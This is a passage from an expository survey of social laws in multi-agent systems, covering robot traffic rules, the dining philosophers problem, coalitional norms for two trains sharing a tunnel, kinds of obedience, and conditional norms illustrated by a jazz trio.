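The law "always move clockwise" works for the same reason as the snake route. A second, less restrictive law always lets a robot move forwards, but lets it stay only if no robot is directly behind it and move backwards only if the two stations behind it are both free. If two robots are next to each other, the one in front must move forwards, so the one behind can safely advance or stay. Although no robot on a circle is first or last, one robot in any pair of neighbours is in front, provided that all the robots agree on which way is clockwise.

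On a full track, all the robots see the same thing, so no position rule can give them different instructions. They don't need different instructions, because they can all move clockwise at once. But position doesn't help when agents in similar situations must act differently, as the dining philosophers must.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz use the two laws to illustrate two criteria for choosing among useful laws. A useful law is minimal if no smaller set of its prohibitions would also be a useful law. One law is simpler than another if it treats alike some situations that the other treats differently, so robots make fewer distinctions and may need fewer sensors. A useful law is simple if no other useful law is simpler.

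"Always move clockwise" is simple, since it prescribes the same action everywhere. It is not minimal, because it forbids a robot to stay put even when no robot is behind it. The second law is minimal, but a robot has to distinguish three situations: another robot is directly behind it, the nearest robot behind it is two stations back, or neither. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no law for the track is both minimal and simple.

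They also prove that such a law exists for a grid on which robots can sense only their own position. The robots start on the border. They travel from the lower right corner to the upper left, mostly with a free choice between moving up and moving left, then return down the leftmost column and along the bottom row. A lap takes 4(n − 1) steps whichever route a robot chooses, and the border has 4(n − 1) points, so each robot starts at a different stage of the lap and no two are ever at the same stage. The stage works like an identifying number, except that it comes from the robot's starting point and the robot does not have to know it. Starting on the border matters because two robots placed side by side on a diagonal inside the grid could collide on their first move.

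Onn and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Determination of social laws for multi-agent mobilization*, extend this idea to any network that stays connected when any one of its junctions is removed. Robots enter at the same junction, one time unit apart. The law sets a direction and a speed for each link it keeps open, so that a robot reaches a given junction a fixed time after last passing the entry point, whichever route it took. On a network shaped like the edges of a cube, a lap takes six time units and up to six robots can share the network. To add a seventh, the designer has to lower the speed on the links back to the entry point. Here too, the law depends on the number of robots but not on their identities.

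### What position cannot replace

A rule based on position is reliable only if the robots move reliably. Fernandez and colleagues place two agents in opposite corners of a grid of two by two points and have them trade places. Without a law, neither can be sure of avoiding a collision, but if both may move only clockwise, both arrive safely. On longer grids where moves sometimes take an agent to the wrong neighbouring point, a clockwise law no longer guarantees this. A slip can take a robot out of the clockwise flow, though it doesn't change the robot's number. They also tested a law that makes agents move slowly, which prevents slips in one of their models. Adding it to the clockwise law brought a net benefit on short grids but a net loss on long ones.

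A law that names agents can also spare most of them a duty that only one needs to perform. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's general model allows a different law for each agent. They use this in an example where computer processes must agree on a value, 0 or 1, by a deadline, and at least one process has to send a message. Their law appoints one process as the "general", which must broadcast its initial value if no process has sent a message before the last moment.

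The processes have no positions, but a rule without names would also work. If everyone has been silent, everyone broadcasts, and all adopt the majority value. This rule would not be minimal, since the designer could exempt all but one process from broadcasting. As with the two robots that carry the oxygen tank, naming an agent is not necessary for the result, but it restricts the others less.

Other objectives concern particular robots, and a position rule may be unable to meet them. Suppose robot 1 is too heavy for a bridge that robot 2 needs to cross. If both can reach the bridge, a position rule that stops robot 1 there also stops robot 2. The designer could start robot 1 on a separate circuit that never leads to the bridge, but then robot 1 can't reach any destination that only robot 2's circuit passes. Otherwise the law has to name robot 1 or refer to some lasting property, such as its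 weight.

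## Dining philosophers: when every position looks the same

The dining philosophers problem has the same circular symmetry as the robots' full track, but its agents cannot all succeed by acting alike. Dijkstra (1971) used it in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* to model computer processes that share equipment. Five philosophers sit at a round table, each alternating between thinking and eating. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and eating the spaghetti takes two forks. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, so two neighbours can never eat at the same time.

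An obvious rule is to pick up the left fork as soon as it is free, then the right fork as soon as that is free, eat, and put both down. But if all five philosophers get hungry at the same time, they can deadlock even though they all obey the rule. Each takes the left fork and waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding and won't put down before eating.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, distinguish two standards that a better rule might meet. A system is deadlock-free if, whenever someone is hungry, someone eventually eats. It is lockout-free if every hungry philosopher eventually eats. Dijkstra's solution is only deadlock-free. The philosophers consult a common record, one at a time, and a hungry philosopher may start eating if neither neighbour is eating. But two neighbours can starve the philosopher between them by timing their meals so that at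 least one is always eating.

### Why identical rules fail

Lehmann and Rabin proved that no deterministic rule is deadlock-free if all the philosophers follow the same rule and start in the same state. The result also requires that the forks start alike and that the philosophers communicate only through memory they share with a neighbour. The philosophers must start in the same state because a designer could use different starting states to give each one a different program.

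The 1981 paper only outlines the proof, but the steps are short:

1. Let the philosophers act in turn around the table, with one small action each per round. A small action can inspect or change one fork, or the memory attached to it.
2. Suppose that a round begins with all the philosophers in the same internal state and all the forks in the same condition. For example, every fork is on the table, or every philosopher is holding the left one.
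3. The same rule applied to the same state gives the same action. If one philosopher reaches left, they all do. Each has a different left fork, so they don't interfere with each other and the order within the round makes no difference. They all find the same thing and change state in the same way.
4. The round therefore ends with everyone in the same state again. Since the first round begins that way, so does every later one.
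5. If one philosopher ever got two forks, all five would have two by the end of that round. That would take ten forks, and there are five. So nobody ever eats.

Other schedules might break the symmetry, but a rule that guarantees a meal has to work under this one too. Better memory doesn't help, because even if the philosophers remember everything that has happened, their memories stay identical. They can count rounds, but a rule like "eat in round 3" applies to all of them.

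An anonymous norm can never rule out that all agents act alike in a single step, and here it cannot rule this out over any number of steps. Leaving the philosophers some choice does not help, because they may all make the same choice every time. A position rule does not help either, because all the seats look the same. Under either kind of norm, the philosophers could all obey the norm without any of them ever eating.

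Dana Angluin had published a related result in 1980. According to Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, Angluin asked how much the processors in a network need to know about their own and each other's identities to do anything useful. One such task is electing a leader, where exactly one processor declares itself in charge. Identical deterministic processors in a ring cannot do this because, as Aspnes explains in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), when one claims the position, all the others do too. If the philosophers could elect a leader, their problem would be easy, because the leader could reach for the right-hand fork first.

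Some rules that look symmetric depend on a tie-breaker outside the rule. Around the time of the theorem, Nissim Francez and Michael Rodeh proposed a deterministic, symmetric solution in the programming language CSP, which seems to contradict it. Lehmann and Rabin conclude that CSP itself cannot be implemented in a deterministic and fully distributed way, so any implementation of it has to break the symmetry somewhere. Dijkstra also considered letting a philosopher take both forks in one indivisible action. That prevents the deadlock, but when two neighbours reach for the same fork at once, something other than the rule must decide who gets it.

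### One philosopher reaches the other way

The simplest remedy is an exception for one named philosopher. Philosophers 1 to 4 take the left fork first, and philosopher 5 takes the right fork first. A deadlock would require all five to hold the fork on the same side while waiting for the other. This cannot happen, because philosopher 5 waits for a second fork only while holding the right one, and the others only while holding the left.

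Dijkstra gave a more general version in *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, in which the forks are numbered and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered one first. If philosopher 1 sits between forks 1 and 2, philosopher 2 between forks 2 and 3, and so on, then the first four philosophers reach left first, and philosopher 5, between forks 5 and 1, reaches right first. The behaviour is the same as before, but now the forks have the names and everyone follows the same instruction. This is a position rule, and it works because the numbers make the seats different.

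The proof also covers tables of other shapes, where a philosopher may have any number of neighbours. Suppose a philosopher waits for ever for fork p. The neighbour holding p must also be waiting for ever, and since that neighbour picks up forks in order, the missing fork has a higher number than p. Its holder is waiting for a still higher one, and so on. This chain must end, because whoever holds the highest-numbered fork has no further fork to wait for. The argument rules out lockout as well as deadlock, provided that a philosopher who puts a fork down lets a waiting neighbour have it.

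Dijkstra called the trick "ugly" because the numbering is arbitrary. The numbering also affects the order in which the philosophers eat. Suppose all five become hungry together and act in turn, starting with philosopher 1. The first four take their left forks, and philosopher 5 finds fork 1 gone. Philosopher 4 then takes fork 5, the only one left on the table, and eats. That frees a fork for philosopher 3, then 2, then 1, and philosopher 5 eats last. Nobody starves, but whenever this situation recurs, they eat in the same order, and philosopher 5 waits longest because of a seat number.

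### Tossing a coin

Lehmann and Rabin kept the philosophers identical and gave each one a coin. A hungry philosopher tosses it to choose the left or right fork, waits until that fork is free and picks it up. If the other fork is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again.

If all five toss at once, they choose the same side with probability 2/32, or 1 in 16. Eventually, two neighbours reach away from each other, so neither tries first for the fork between them. During a deadlock, everyone would keep tossing and this pattern would keep recurring. Each time, there is at least an even chance that one of the two neighbours eats soon afterwards. A deadlock therefore has probability zero. This holds even if an adversary who sees every past toss decides who acts next, as long as the adversary cannot foresee future tosses and keeps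 giving every philosopher turns.

The five could in principle toss "left" together for ever, although the probability of this is zero, so the coin does not guarantee a meal in the sense used for norms. There is also no deadline by which someone is certain to have eaten. Aspnes explains that if there were one, the designer could fix all the tosses in advance and obtain a deterministic solution, which Angluin's argument excludes. The chance that all five agree in every one of ten rounds of simultaneous tosses is about one in a trillion, and it stays above zero for any finite number of rounds.

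*Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, a program that verifies probabilistic systems, reports a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala on the wait until someone eats. If no philosopher who is trying to eat waits more than one time unit for a chance to act, someone eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8, even in the worst case. The chance that nobody has eaten after ten 13-unit periods is then at most (7/8)^10, or about 26%, and after forty it is below 0.5%.

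The coin also doesn't guarantee that any particular philosopher will eat. Lehmann and Rabin proved that an adversary can schedule the actions so that, with probability one, all but one of the philosophers starve. The method works at a round table, but Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) show in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that it fails for some other arrangements of philosophers and forks. In their alternative, the philosophers give the forks random priorities, which produces something like the numbering that the designer had to impose in Dijkstra's solution.

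Both remedies have helped language models. In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five copies of the same model acted as the philosophers and moved simultaneously. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs with the default instructions. They never deadlocked when their grab order depended on whether their seat number was odd or even (20 runs), or when they were told to wait a random turn or two before grabbing (another 20 runs). Memory of past steps alone had no detectable effect.

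In a follow-up with other models, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), copies of Mistral-Small 24B avoided deadlock in 83% of runs with five philosophers, but nobody ate in any of them. The test counted a deadlock only when every philosopher held one fork and was waiting for the other. By Lehmann and Rabin's definition, a table where hungry philosophers never eat is deadlocked no matter where the forks are.

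### Remembering who ate last

Memory can keep the same philosopher from always having the advantage once something else has broken the symmetry, but it cannot break a perfect symmetry itself. Lehmann and Rabin's "courteous" philosophers still toss coins, but each also signals hunger to both neighbours, and a mark on each fork shows which of its two users ate last. A philosopher may not pick up a first fork if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and the philosopher was the last of the two to eat. With these additions, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability one.

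*Preserving Asymmetry by Symmetric Processes and Distributed Fair Conflict Resolution* (Chandy and Misra, 1983) solves the problem without the coin. Each fork is either clean or dirty, and eating makes both of a philosopher's forks dirty. A hungry philosopher asks the neighbours for any missing forks. A neighbour who isn't eating must clean a dirty fork and hand it over, but may keep a clean one until after the next meal. Whoever has just eaten therefore has to give way to both neighbours. At a round table, this takes at most four messages per meal.

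Everyone follows the same rule and nobody has a permanent rank, yet every hungry philosopher eats within a finite time. The theorem doesn't apply because the starting positions differ. All the forks start dirty, and the designer places them so that the resulting priorities do not form a circle. For example, philosopher 1 can start with two forks, philosophers 2 to 4 with their right forks, and philosopher 5 with none. Philosopher 5 then has first claim on the two forks it shares with its neighbours.

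If instead everyone starts with a dirty left fork, the rule fails. Suppose all five become hungry and act in lockstep. Each asks for the fork on the right and has to hand over the one on the left. Now everyone has a clean right fork, which nobody is obliged to give up, so they are all stuck.

Chandy and Misra describe the aim as "short-term asymmetry and long-term symmetry". At any moment, the rule gives some philosophers priority over others, but a philosopher who eats then passes that priority on. With numbered forks, the designer's arbitrary numbering continues to have an effect for as long as the system runs.

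Philosophers can also use memory to eat in the order in which they became hungry. Dijkstra proposed such a rule, in which a newly hungry philosopher gives way to any neighbour who is already hungry or eating. The rule prevents starvation, but it requires that two neighbours never announce their hunger at the same instant. Dijkstra pointed out that preventing this takes the same kind of mutual exclusion as preventing them from eating together. One solution is to number the forks, but use the numbers only during the brief announcement.

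### Norms that change state

The norms in the earlier examples forbid the same actions whenever the same state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) call such norms static in *Normative Multiagent Systems* and give an example where no static norm is adequate.

A producer makes one unit of a good at a time, and two consumers each need one. After receiving a unit, a consumer soon asks for another, so the system keeps returning to the state where both are waiting. The objective is that it must always be possible for a waiting consumer to get a unit eventually, and that every waiting consumer must in fact get one. None of the three static norms for the state where both are waiting meets this objective.

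| Norm when both consumers are waiting | What happens |
|---|---|
| The producer may not serve consumer 1 | Consumer 1 never gets a unit |
| The producer may not serve consumer 2 | Consumer 2 never gets a unit |
| The producer may serve either | The producer may choose the same consumer every time |
| The producer must serve them alternately | Each gets a unit every other round |

The last row requires what Huang and colleagues call a dynamic norm, which has a state of its own. Here that state is a counter that shows whose turn it is. One function determines the prohibitions from the counter and the state of the system, and a second updates the counter. The norm needs the counter because the system's own states don't record whose turn it is. If they did, a static norm would be enough.

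Their general version has several producers, each with a counter that cycles through all the consumers, and it needs a small correction. In their example, with two producers and three consumers, the counters require producer 1 to serve consumer 2 in the second round. But consumer 2 needs only what producer 2 makes and has not asked producer 1 for anything. The norm should apply only if the consumer whose turn it is has a request waiting with that producer. Every request is then met within as many rounds as there are consumers, because it stays open until the counter reaches the consumer who made it.

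Huang and colleagues also offer a norm that replaces each counter with a first-come-first-served queue. No consumer has a fixed place in the queue, but it still has to record who is waiting. Dijkstra made the same point about a "secretary", a process that can make others wait when they request permission. It has to identify each caller so that it can wake the right one later. If two requests arrive in the same round, something still has to determine which goes first.

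Dynamic norms are harder to design than static ones. Deciding whether a suitable static norm exists is NP-complete, while for dynamic norms the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any general method needs exponential time in the worst case. Dynamic norms can also be harder for a newcomer to work out. With one producer and consumers who always want more, the counter and the queue can lead to the same sequence of deliveries, so a new consumer who only watches cannot tell which norm is in force.

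### Sharing the burden

A rota is non-anonymous on any given day, but over a full cycle it can treat everyone alike. In the workforce example where the norm had to name agents, 70 of the 80 obedient workers had to do task 1 and the other ten task 2. If the workers face the same state every morning, a static norm that fixes who does what sends the same ten to task 2 every day. A dynamic norm can divide the 80 into eight groups of ten and send a different group each day. The number of workers on each task stays the same, so the steering coalition keeps the same abilities, and after eight days each worker has done task 2 once. The order of the groups is arbitrary, but it affects only when each worker's turn comes.

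But rotation can make the outcome depend on more agents. In Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's example of processes that must agree on a value, a single "general" has to broadcast if all the others have been silent. If the general is always the same process, the designer can choose the most reliable one. If the duty rotates each time the processes need a new agreement, every process has to be reliable when its turn comes. A designer who knows that some agents will not comply may therefore have to leave them out of the rotation, and the agents who do comply then take more turns.

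## Two trains and one tunnel: rules addressed to a pair

The basic constraint on the philosophers, that two neighbours must not eat at the same time, restricts a pair, since either neighbour may eat while the other thinks. The norms in the examples so far forbid actions to one agent at a time, so a designer can rule out a combination of actions only by restricting one of the agents involved. Knobbout and Dastani's coalition norms can restrict the pair itself, and their worked example has two trains.

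The trains stand at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for one. Each can wait or go. If both go, they crash. If both wait, they face the same choice again. If one goes while the other waits, the first gets through, and the other can then go. The goal is for both to get through eventually without a crash.

Without a norm, neither train can ensure this alone. A train that goes may meet the other in the tunnel, and a train that waits may wait forever. Together, the trains can ensure it, but they can also ensure a crash.

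### Rules for each train

Like the two agents in the hall with two doors, the trains have to do different things at first, so an anonymous norm that forbids individual actions fails. If it forbids both trains to go, they wait and block the tunnel for ever. If it forbids both to wait, they crash. If it forbids neither action, either outcome is possible.

A norm that names the trains solves the problem by forbidding train 1 from waiting and train 2 from going. It applies only in the initial state, so train 2 may go once train 1 is through. The designer could instead use a rule based on position and let the eastbound train go first.

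Unlike the hall, the tunnel has a safe default, which is to wait, so "Nobody may go" prevents a crash even if only one train obeys. In that case, the disobedient train can also get both trains through by going first. The tunnel is blocked for certain only if both trains obey.

### Rules for the pair

The rule "not both go" forbids only the crash. It is a joint prohibition, since each train may go as long as the other doesn't. It is also anonymous, because swapping the two trains' actions never turns a permitted combination into a forbidden one.

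No list of forbidden actions for each train has the same effect as a rule addressed to the pair. To rule out the crash, the list must forbid "go" to at least one train, which also stops that train from going harmlessly while the other waits. If the list has to treat the trains alike, it must forbid "go" to both, so both can only wait.

Designers of learning systems face the same difficulty. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies shields, filters that block unsafe actions. In its opening example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. If each agent has a separate shield that permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both can choose only 0. To let agent 1 choose 1, Adalat and colleagues oblige agent 2 to choose 0, which amounts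 to naming an agent.

In one of their test cases, two simulated trains meet on a single track and must avoid deadlock. For this case, their program considered 4,097 combinations of local obligations, which could include rules such as "train 1 yields to train 2", and certified 337 of them as safe.

In the initial state of the tunnel example, there are four joint actions, and a norm must permit at least one, so there are 15 possible norms. Nine of them consist of individual prohibitions, as in the hall. The other six forbid sets of joint actions that no list of individual prohibitions can forbid exactly.

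| Class of norm | Number | Example | Best result if both trains obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, individual | 3 | Nobody may go | No crash, but nobody gets through |
| Non-anonymous, individual | 6 | Train 1 may not wait, and train 2 may not go | Both get through, in a fixed order |
| Anonymous, joint | 4 | Not both go, and not both wait | Both get through, in an order they must settle |
| Non-anonymous, joint | 2 | Train 1 may not wait while train 2 goes | A crash remains possible |

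Naming trains and prohibiting joint actions are thus two separate ways to solve the tunnel problem, and no single rule needs to do both. Adding a third train with its own track would require a rule that does both. "Trains 1 and 2 may not both go" doesn't restrict train 3, so it isn't anonymous, and no list of individual prohibitions matches it.

Joint prohibitions add many more norms when there are many agents. With ten agents and two actions, there are three anonymous norms if the designer can forbid only individual actions. If the designer can forbid any set of the 11 profiles, there are 2^11 − 1 = 2,047.

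### Who goes first

The rule "not both go" prevents a crash, but the trains may still wait forever. If the designer adds "not both wait", only two joint actions remain, and both lead to the objective. In theory, if the trains obey both rules, they are then guaranteed to get through without anyone directing them.

However, the rule doesn't tell either train what to do. Each should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes. If the trains choose independently and each goes with probability p, the probability that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. It reaches that maximum when p is one half, and the trains then crash a quarter of the time.

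*Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (Sergot, 2008) distinguishes system norms, which express the designer's view of how the whole system should behave, from agent-specific norms, which are meant to go into an individual agent's program. "Exactly one train goes" is a natural system norm, but somebody still has to turn it into instructions for each train.

The trains might decide for themselves which goes first. *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, by Tamminga and Duijf, studies groups whose members design and publicly adopt a plan to coordinate their actions. If the trains adopt the plan "train 1 goes first", they have made a non-anonymous norm, and the designer has avoided naming a train only by leaving the trains to do it.

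Identical trains with deterministic programs may be unable to take this step, for the same reason that identical philosophers cannot eat. But they can each toss a coin and announce the result. If the results differ, the train with heads goes first, and otherwise they toss again. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance that ten rounds are not enough is 1 in 1,024. The trains never risk a crash, because neither moves until they have settled the order. If they run out of time, they can both wait, which breaks only the less important half of the rule.

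### Coalitional norms

Wu, Wang and Xie (2011), in *A Framework for Coalitional Normative Systems*, define a general form of joint prohibition. A coalitional norm consists of a coalition and, for each state, a set of joint actions that its members must not take. At least one joint action must remain permitted. If the coalition contains all the agents, the designer can forbid any set of joint actions that meets this condition.

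They show the difference from individual norms with two agents who each choose action 1 or action 2. The four joint actions lead to four different states, and the coalitional norm forbids only (1,2), where agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2. Suppose an individual norm had the same effect:

1. To rule out (1,2), it must forbid action 1 to agent 1 or action 2 to agent 2.
2. If it forbids action 1 to agent 1, it also rules out (1,1).
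3. If it forbids action 2 to agent 2, it also rules out (2,2).
4. The coalitional norm permits both (1,1) and (2,2), so no individual norm matches it.

An individual norm permits every combination of the actions that it permits to each agent, so it cannot express a set of permitted joint actions that includes (1,1) and (2,2) but not (1,2). A designer who needs individual norms must therefore look for a smaller set that they can express. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes earlier work that treats this search as a logic problem for a computer, which must find a set of actions for each agent such that every combination is safe.

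Conversely, a coalitional norm can always replace an individual one by forbidding every joint action that contains an action the individual norm forbids. For example, forbidding action 1 to agent 1 and action 2 to agent 2 rules out three of the four joint actions and leaves only (2,1).

If the number of agents is fixed, the extra precision does not make the designer's basic computing problems harder in the worst case. A program can check in polynomial time whether a given coalitional norm meets an objective. Deciding whether a suitable one exists is NP-complete, as it is for individual norms.

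Coalitional norms require communication. Wu and colleagues assume that a coalition's members negotiate before they act, so that they never choose a forbidden combination of actions. Wu and colleagues also look for compact norms, because larger coalitions need more complicated negotiations with more room for error. A norm is compact if it meets the objective and no norm for a smaller part of its coalition does.

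Compactness can favour naming an agent. If the only objective is to avoid a crash, "not both go" is not compact, because "train 1 must wait" prevents a crash without train 2's help or any negotiation. But "train 1 must wait" also forbids train 1 to go alone, so "not both go" is less restrictive. The designer must choose between leaving the trains more freedom and relying on fewer of them. If the objective is for exactly one train to go at the next step, a norm for one train is not enough, because the other train could make the same move.

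Wu and colleagues also prove that a coalitional norm cannot give new abilities to a group that includes the whole coalition, since anything the group can do within the norm it could already do without the norm. The two trains together could always get through safely, so the norm matters when they don't act as one group with that aim.

### When each can but both cannot

A joint prohibition also changes what it means for an agent to be able to ensure something. In the logic of Wu and colleagues, train 1 can ensure under "not both go" that it gets through first by going, because the only permitted joint action in which it goes is the one where train 2 waits. By the same reasoning, train 2 can ensure that it gets through first, even though they cannot both be first.

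This is impossible in an ordinary concurrent game structure, where if two separate coalitions can each ensure something, they can ensure both by combining their strategies. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, call the underlying assumption the independence of agents and argue that it is too strong. In one of their examples, two people are in a room with one chair, so either can sit but not both.

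Li and Ju argue against treating actions as mere attempts, which would allow both agents to try to sit. Every combination of actions would then be available, and the model could not accommodate the sensible statement "they cannot sit at the same time". It would also be unclear who gets the chair when both try, whereas ordinary structures need a single outcome.

Li and Ju's logic drops independence, along with the assumptions that every coalition always has an available action and that every full joint action has exactly one outcome. Coalitional norms drop only independence. *The Lattice of Coalition Logics between MCL and CL* (2026) constructs systems that lack only independence, in which each of two agents can ensure its own goal but the two choices cannot occur together.

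Two people physically cannot share the chair, but two trains can enter the tunnel at the same time, with terrible results. The trains' abilities resemble those of the people in the room only if the trains are certain to obey the rule.

Knobbout and Dastani reach the opposite conclusion about the same prohibition. In their logic, a norm for the pair binds only groups that contain both trains. When train 1 considers what it can ensure alone, train 2 is outside its group, so "not both go" does not restrict train 2. If train 1 goes, train 2 may go too. Wu and colleagues' logic suits situations where the trains can be assumed to avoid the forbidden combination, while Knobbout and Dastani's also suits those where the trains have no agreement with each other.

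### Kinds of obedience

Knobbout and Dastani give the trains two norms for the initial state: the trains must not both go, and train 2 must not wait. Knobbout and Dastani then ask what follows from different kinds of obedience.

A group shows coalitional obedience if it breaks no norm addressed to the whole group or to any part of it. It shows total individual obedience if each member keeps the norms addressed to that member alone, whether or not the group keeps its own norms. It shows selective individual obedience if, at every step, at least one member does so, though not necessarily the same member each time. Each of these three types has a counterpart for disobedience, and a seventh type allows any behaviour.

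| Question | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can train 1 get both trains through? | Train 2 may do anything | No |
| Can train 1 get both trains through? | Train 2 obeys its own norm | Yes, by waiting and then going |
| Can train 1 get both trains through? | Train 2 breaks its own norm | Yes, by going at once |
| Can train 2 get both trains through while obeying its own norm? | Train 1 may do anything | No |
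| Can the pair choose to crash? | Total or selective individual obedience | Yes |
| Can the pair choose to crash? | Coalitional obedience | No |

As with the coalition of workers, train 1 must be able to predict the other train's behaviour. It can get both trains through whether train 2 reliably obeys or reliably disobeys, but the two cases require opposite actions. If train 1 goes at once and train 2 obeys, they crash. If train 1 waits and train 2 disobeys, they wait for ever.

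The assumption of selective obedience rules out nothing here. It requires only one obedient member, and train 1 counts as individually obedient whatever it does because it has no norm of its own.

Coalitional obedience leaves a single joint action, in which train 1 waits and train 2 goes. Two individual norms, one forbidding train 1 to go and one forbidding train 2 to wait, would have the same result. But under the individual norms, train 2 can safely go if it knows that train 1 obeys its own norm. Under Knobbout and Dastani's norms, train 1 has no norm of its own, so train 2 can infer nothing from train 1's individual obedience.

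Train 2 therefore risks a crash if it obeys and goes. If it disobeys and waits, it avoids a crash and both trains may still get through later, but they may also end up back where they started.

The philosophers Tamminga and Hindriks argue that a group can have an obligation to bring something about even if no individual in it has that obligation. Each member instead has a "member obligation" to help ensure that the group fulfils its obligation. Train 1 has no such duty in the model. If it had to help the pair avoid a crash, and knew that train 2 must go, it would have to wait.

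A designer cannot always reduce a group's duty to statements about its members. Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021) prove in *An impossibility result on methodological individualism* that no formula in an established logic of individual actions, abilities and obligations can express that a group of two or more agents performs an admissible group action. The example with four joint actions concerns what a norm can permit rather than what a language can express, but in both cases separate descriptions of the individuals omit information about the combination.

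### Pushed into a violation

In Knobbout and Dastani's model, an agent can also break a norm without taking a forbidden action. A violation depends only on how the state changed, so an agent counts as having broken the norm if a forbidden action by that agent could have produced the same change.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 each have a button that lights the same lamp, and a norm forbids agent 1 to press its button. If agent 2 lights the lamp, agent 1 has broken the norm even if it never touched its button, because it could have lit the lamp too. Knobbout and Dastani regard this as a loss of autonomy, which might affect whether an agent wants to join the system. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, defines disobedience as an intentional violation, so agent 1 has not disobeyed by that definition.

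Knobbout and Dastani call a norm self-supporting if agents control whether they break it, and distinguish three grades of such norms. Variations on the lamp example have the same structure as theirs. In each, the norm forbids agent 1 to press its button, which lights the lamp.

| Grade | What it requires | An example that reaches this grade but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Not self-supporting | Nothing | Agent 2's button lights the lamp too |
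| Weakly | No group can force the others into a violation | Instead of pressing, agent 1 sets a switch up or down, and the lamp lights if agent 2's switch matches |
| Strongly | Every group has a way to keep its norms whatever the others do | Agent 2's button lights the lamp too, but agent 1 can unplug it |
| Unconditionally | Only forbidden actions lead to violations | Agent 2's button does nothing |

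With the switches, agent 2 cannot force a violation, because agent 1 has a setting that keeps the lamp dark whatever setting agent 2 chooses. But agent 1 has to choose without knowing agent 2's setting, so it may still light the lamp by accident. If agent 1 can unplug the lamp, doing so is its one safe option. The lamp may still light if agent 1 leaves its button alone, which the norm permits.

The norms for the tunnel reach the highest grade because each of the four joint actions leads to a different state, so anyone who sees the result can tell which trains went. But this grade does not remove train 2's dilemma. The test applies the rule "not both go" only to the pair, so if train 2 obeys its own norm and train 1 drives into it, train 1 does not count as forcing train 2 into a violation.

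Norms that name agents cannot reach the highest grade in an anonymous system. Suppose a norm forbids an action to agent 1 and permits it to agent 2. If agent 2 takes the action while agent 1 does something else, the next state is the same as if they had swapped actions, in which case agent 1 would have broken the norm. In the hall with two doors, the norm sends the agents to different doors. If both obey, the result is the same as if both had disobeyed, so the test counts a violation by each. To enforce such a norm fairly, a monitor needs a record of who did what, which the states of an anonymous system do not provide.

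## A jazz trio: rules that depend on what the others do

Each of the two trains needed an instruction like "go if the other waits, and wait if the other goes". Each instruction governs one agent, but what it forbids depends on what the other agent does. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak introduced such conditional norms because they considered earlier norms "not expressive enough". A list of forbidden actions for each agent in each state cannot make one agent's permitted actions depend on what another agent is doing.

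The plain list is still common, and *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* defines a social law this way. Alechina, Logan and Perelli, in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025), let prohibitions depend on what has happened so far, but not on what the other agents choose at the same moment.

Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak's example is a jazz trio of Keith the pianist, Gary the double-bass player and Jack the drummer. Before the concert, each can stay idle or play the piano, the bass or the drums. The concert happens only if each plays a different instrument. Otherwise, they are back where they started.

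The three players have 4³ = 64 joint actions. The system is anonymous, so only the number of players choosing each action matters, which leaves 20 possible profiles. With the actions in the order idle, piano, bass, drums, the concert requires the profile (0,1,1,1). Six joint actions have this profile, one for each way of assigning the three instruments to the players.

Together, the trio can put on the concert or avoid it. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak want a norm under which the players cannot avoid it if all three obey.

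### The published norm

In their terminology, an individual norm takes a state, an agent and the profile of the other agents, and returns the actions forbidden to that agent. It must always leave at least one action. If the others' profile makes no difference, the norm is "simple", or plain. For the trio, they propose these rules:

- If either of the others is idle, a player may not play anything.
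- If the others are playing bass and drums, Keith must play the piano.
- If the others are playing piano and drums, Gary must play the bass.
- If the others are playing piano and bass, Jack must play the drums.

A joint action is legal if each player's action is permitted given what the other two actually do. If all three stay idle, Keith complies with the norm, because he may not play when the other two are idle. The same is true of Gary and Jack. The norm therefore does not guarantee a concert, since all three can obey it by staying idle.

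The list also leaves out some cases, such as what Gary may do when the others are playing piano and bass. If nothing is forbidden in unlisted cases, all three players can play piano, or Gary and Jack can swap instruments, without breaking a rule.

Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak write that players who comply will play the instruments they know, so the intended rule is probably "if both others are playing, play your own instrument, and otherwise stay idle". This completed norm closes the gaps, but the trio can still comply by doing nothing.

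### Two norms that guarantee the concert

A plain norm that names the players can forbid Keith everything except the piano, Gary everything except the bass and Jack everything except the drums. Only one joint action is then legal, and it produces the concert. The players don't need to know anything about each other's choices.

However, the designer can guarantee the concert only if norms can forbid idling. Alechina and colleagues assume that doing nothing is always available and never illegal, so under their norms all three players may always idle, and the concert might not happen.

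No anonymous plain norm can guarantee it either, because all three players could obey by acting alike. But a conditional norm can guarantee it without names: "Nobody may idle, and nobody may play an instrument that someone else is playing." The other two players occupy at most two instruments, so one is always free. All three obey exactly when they play three different instruments.

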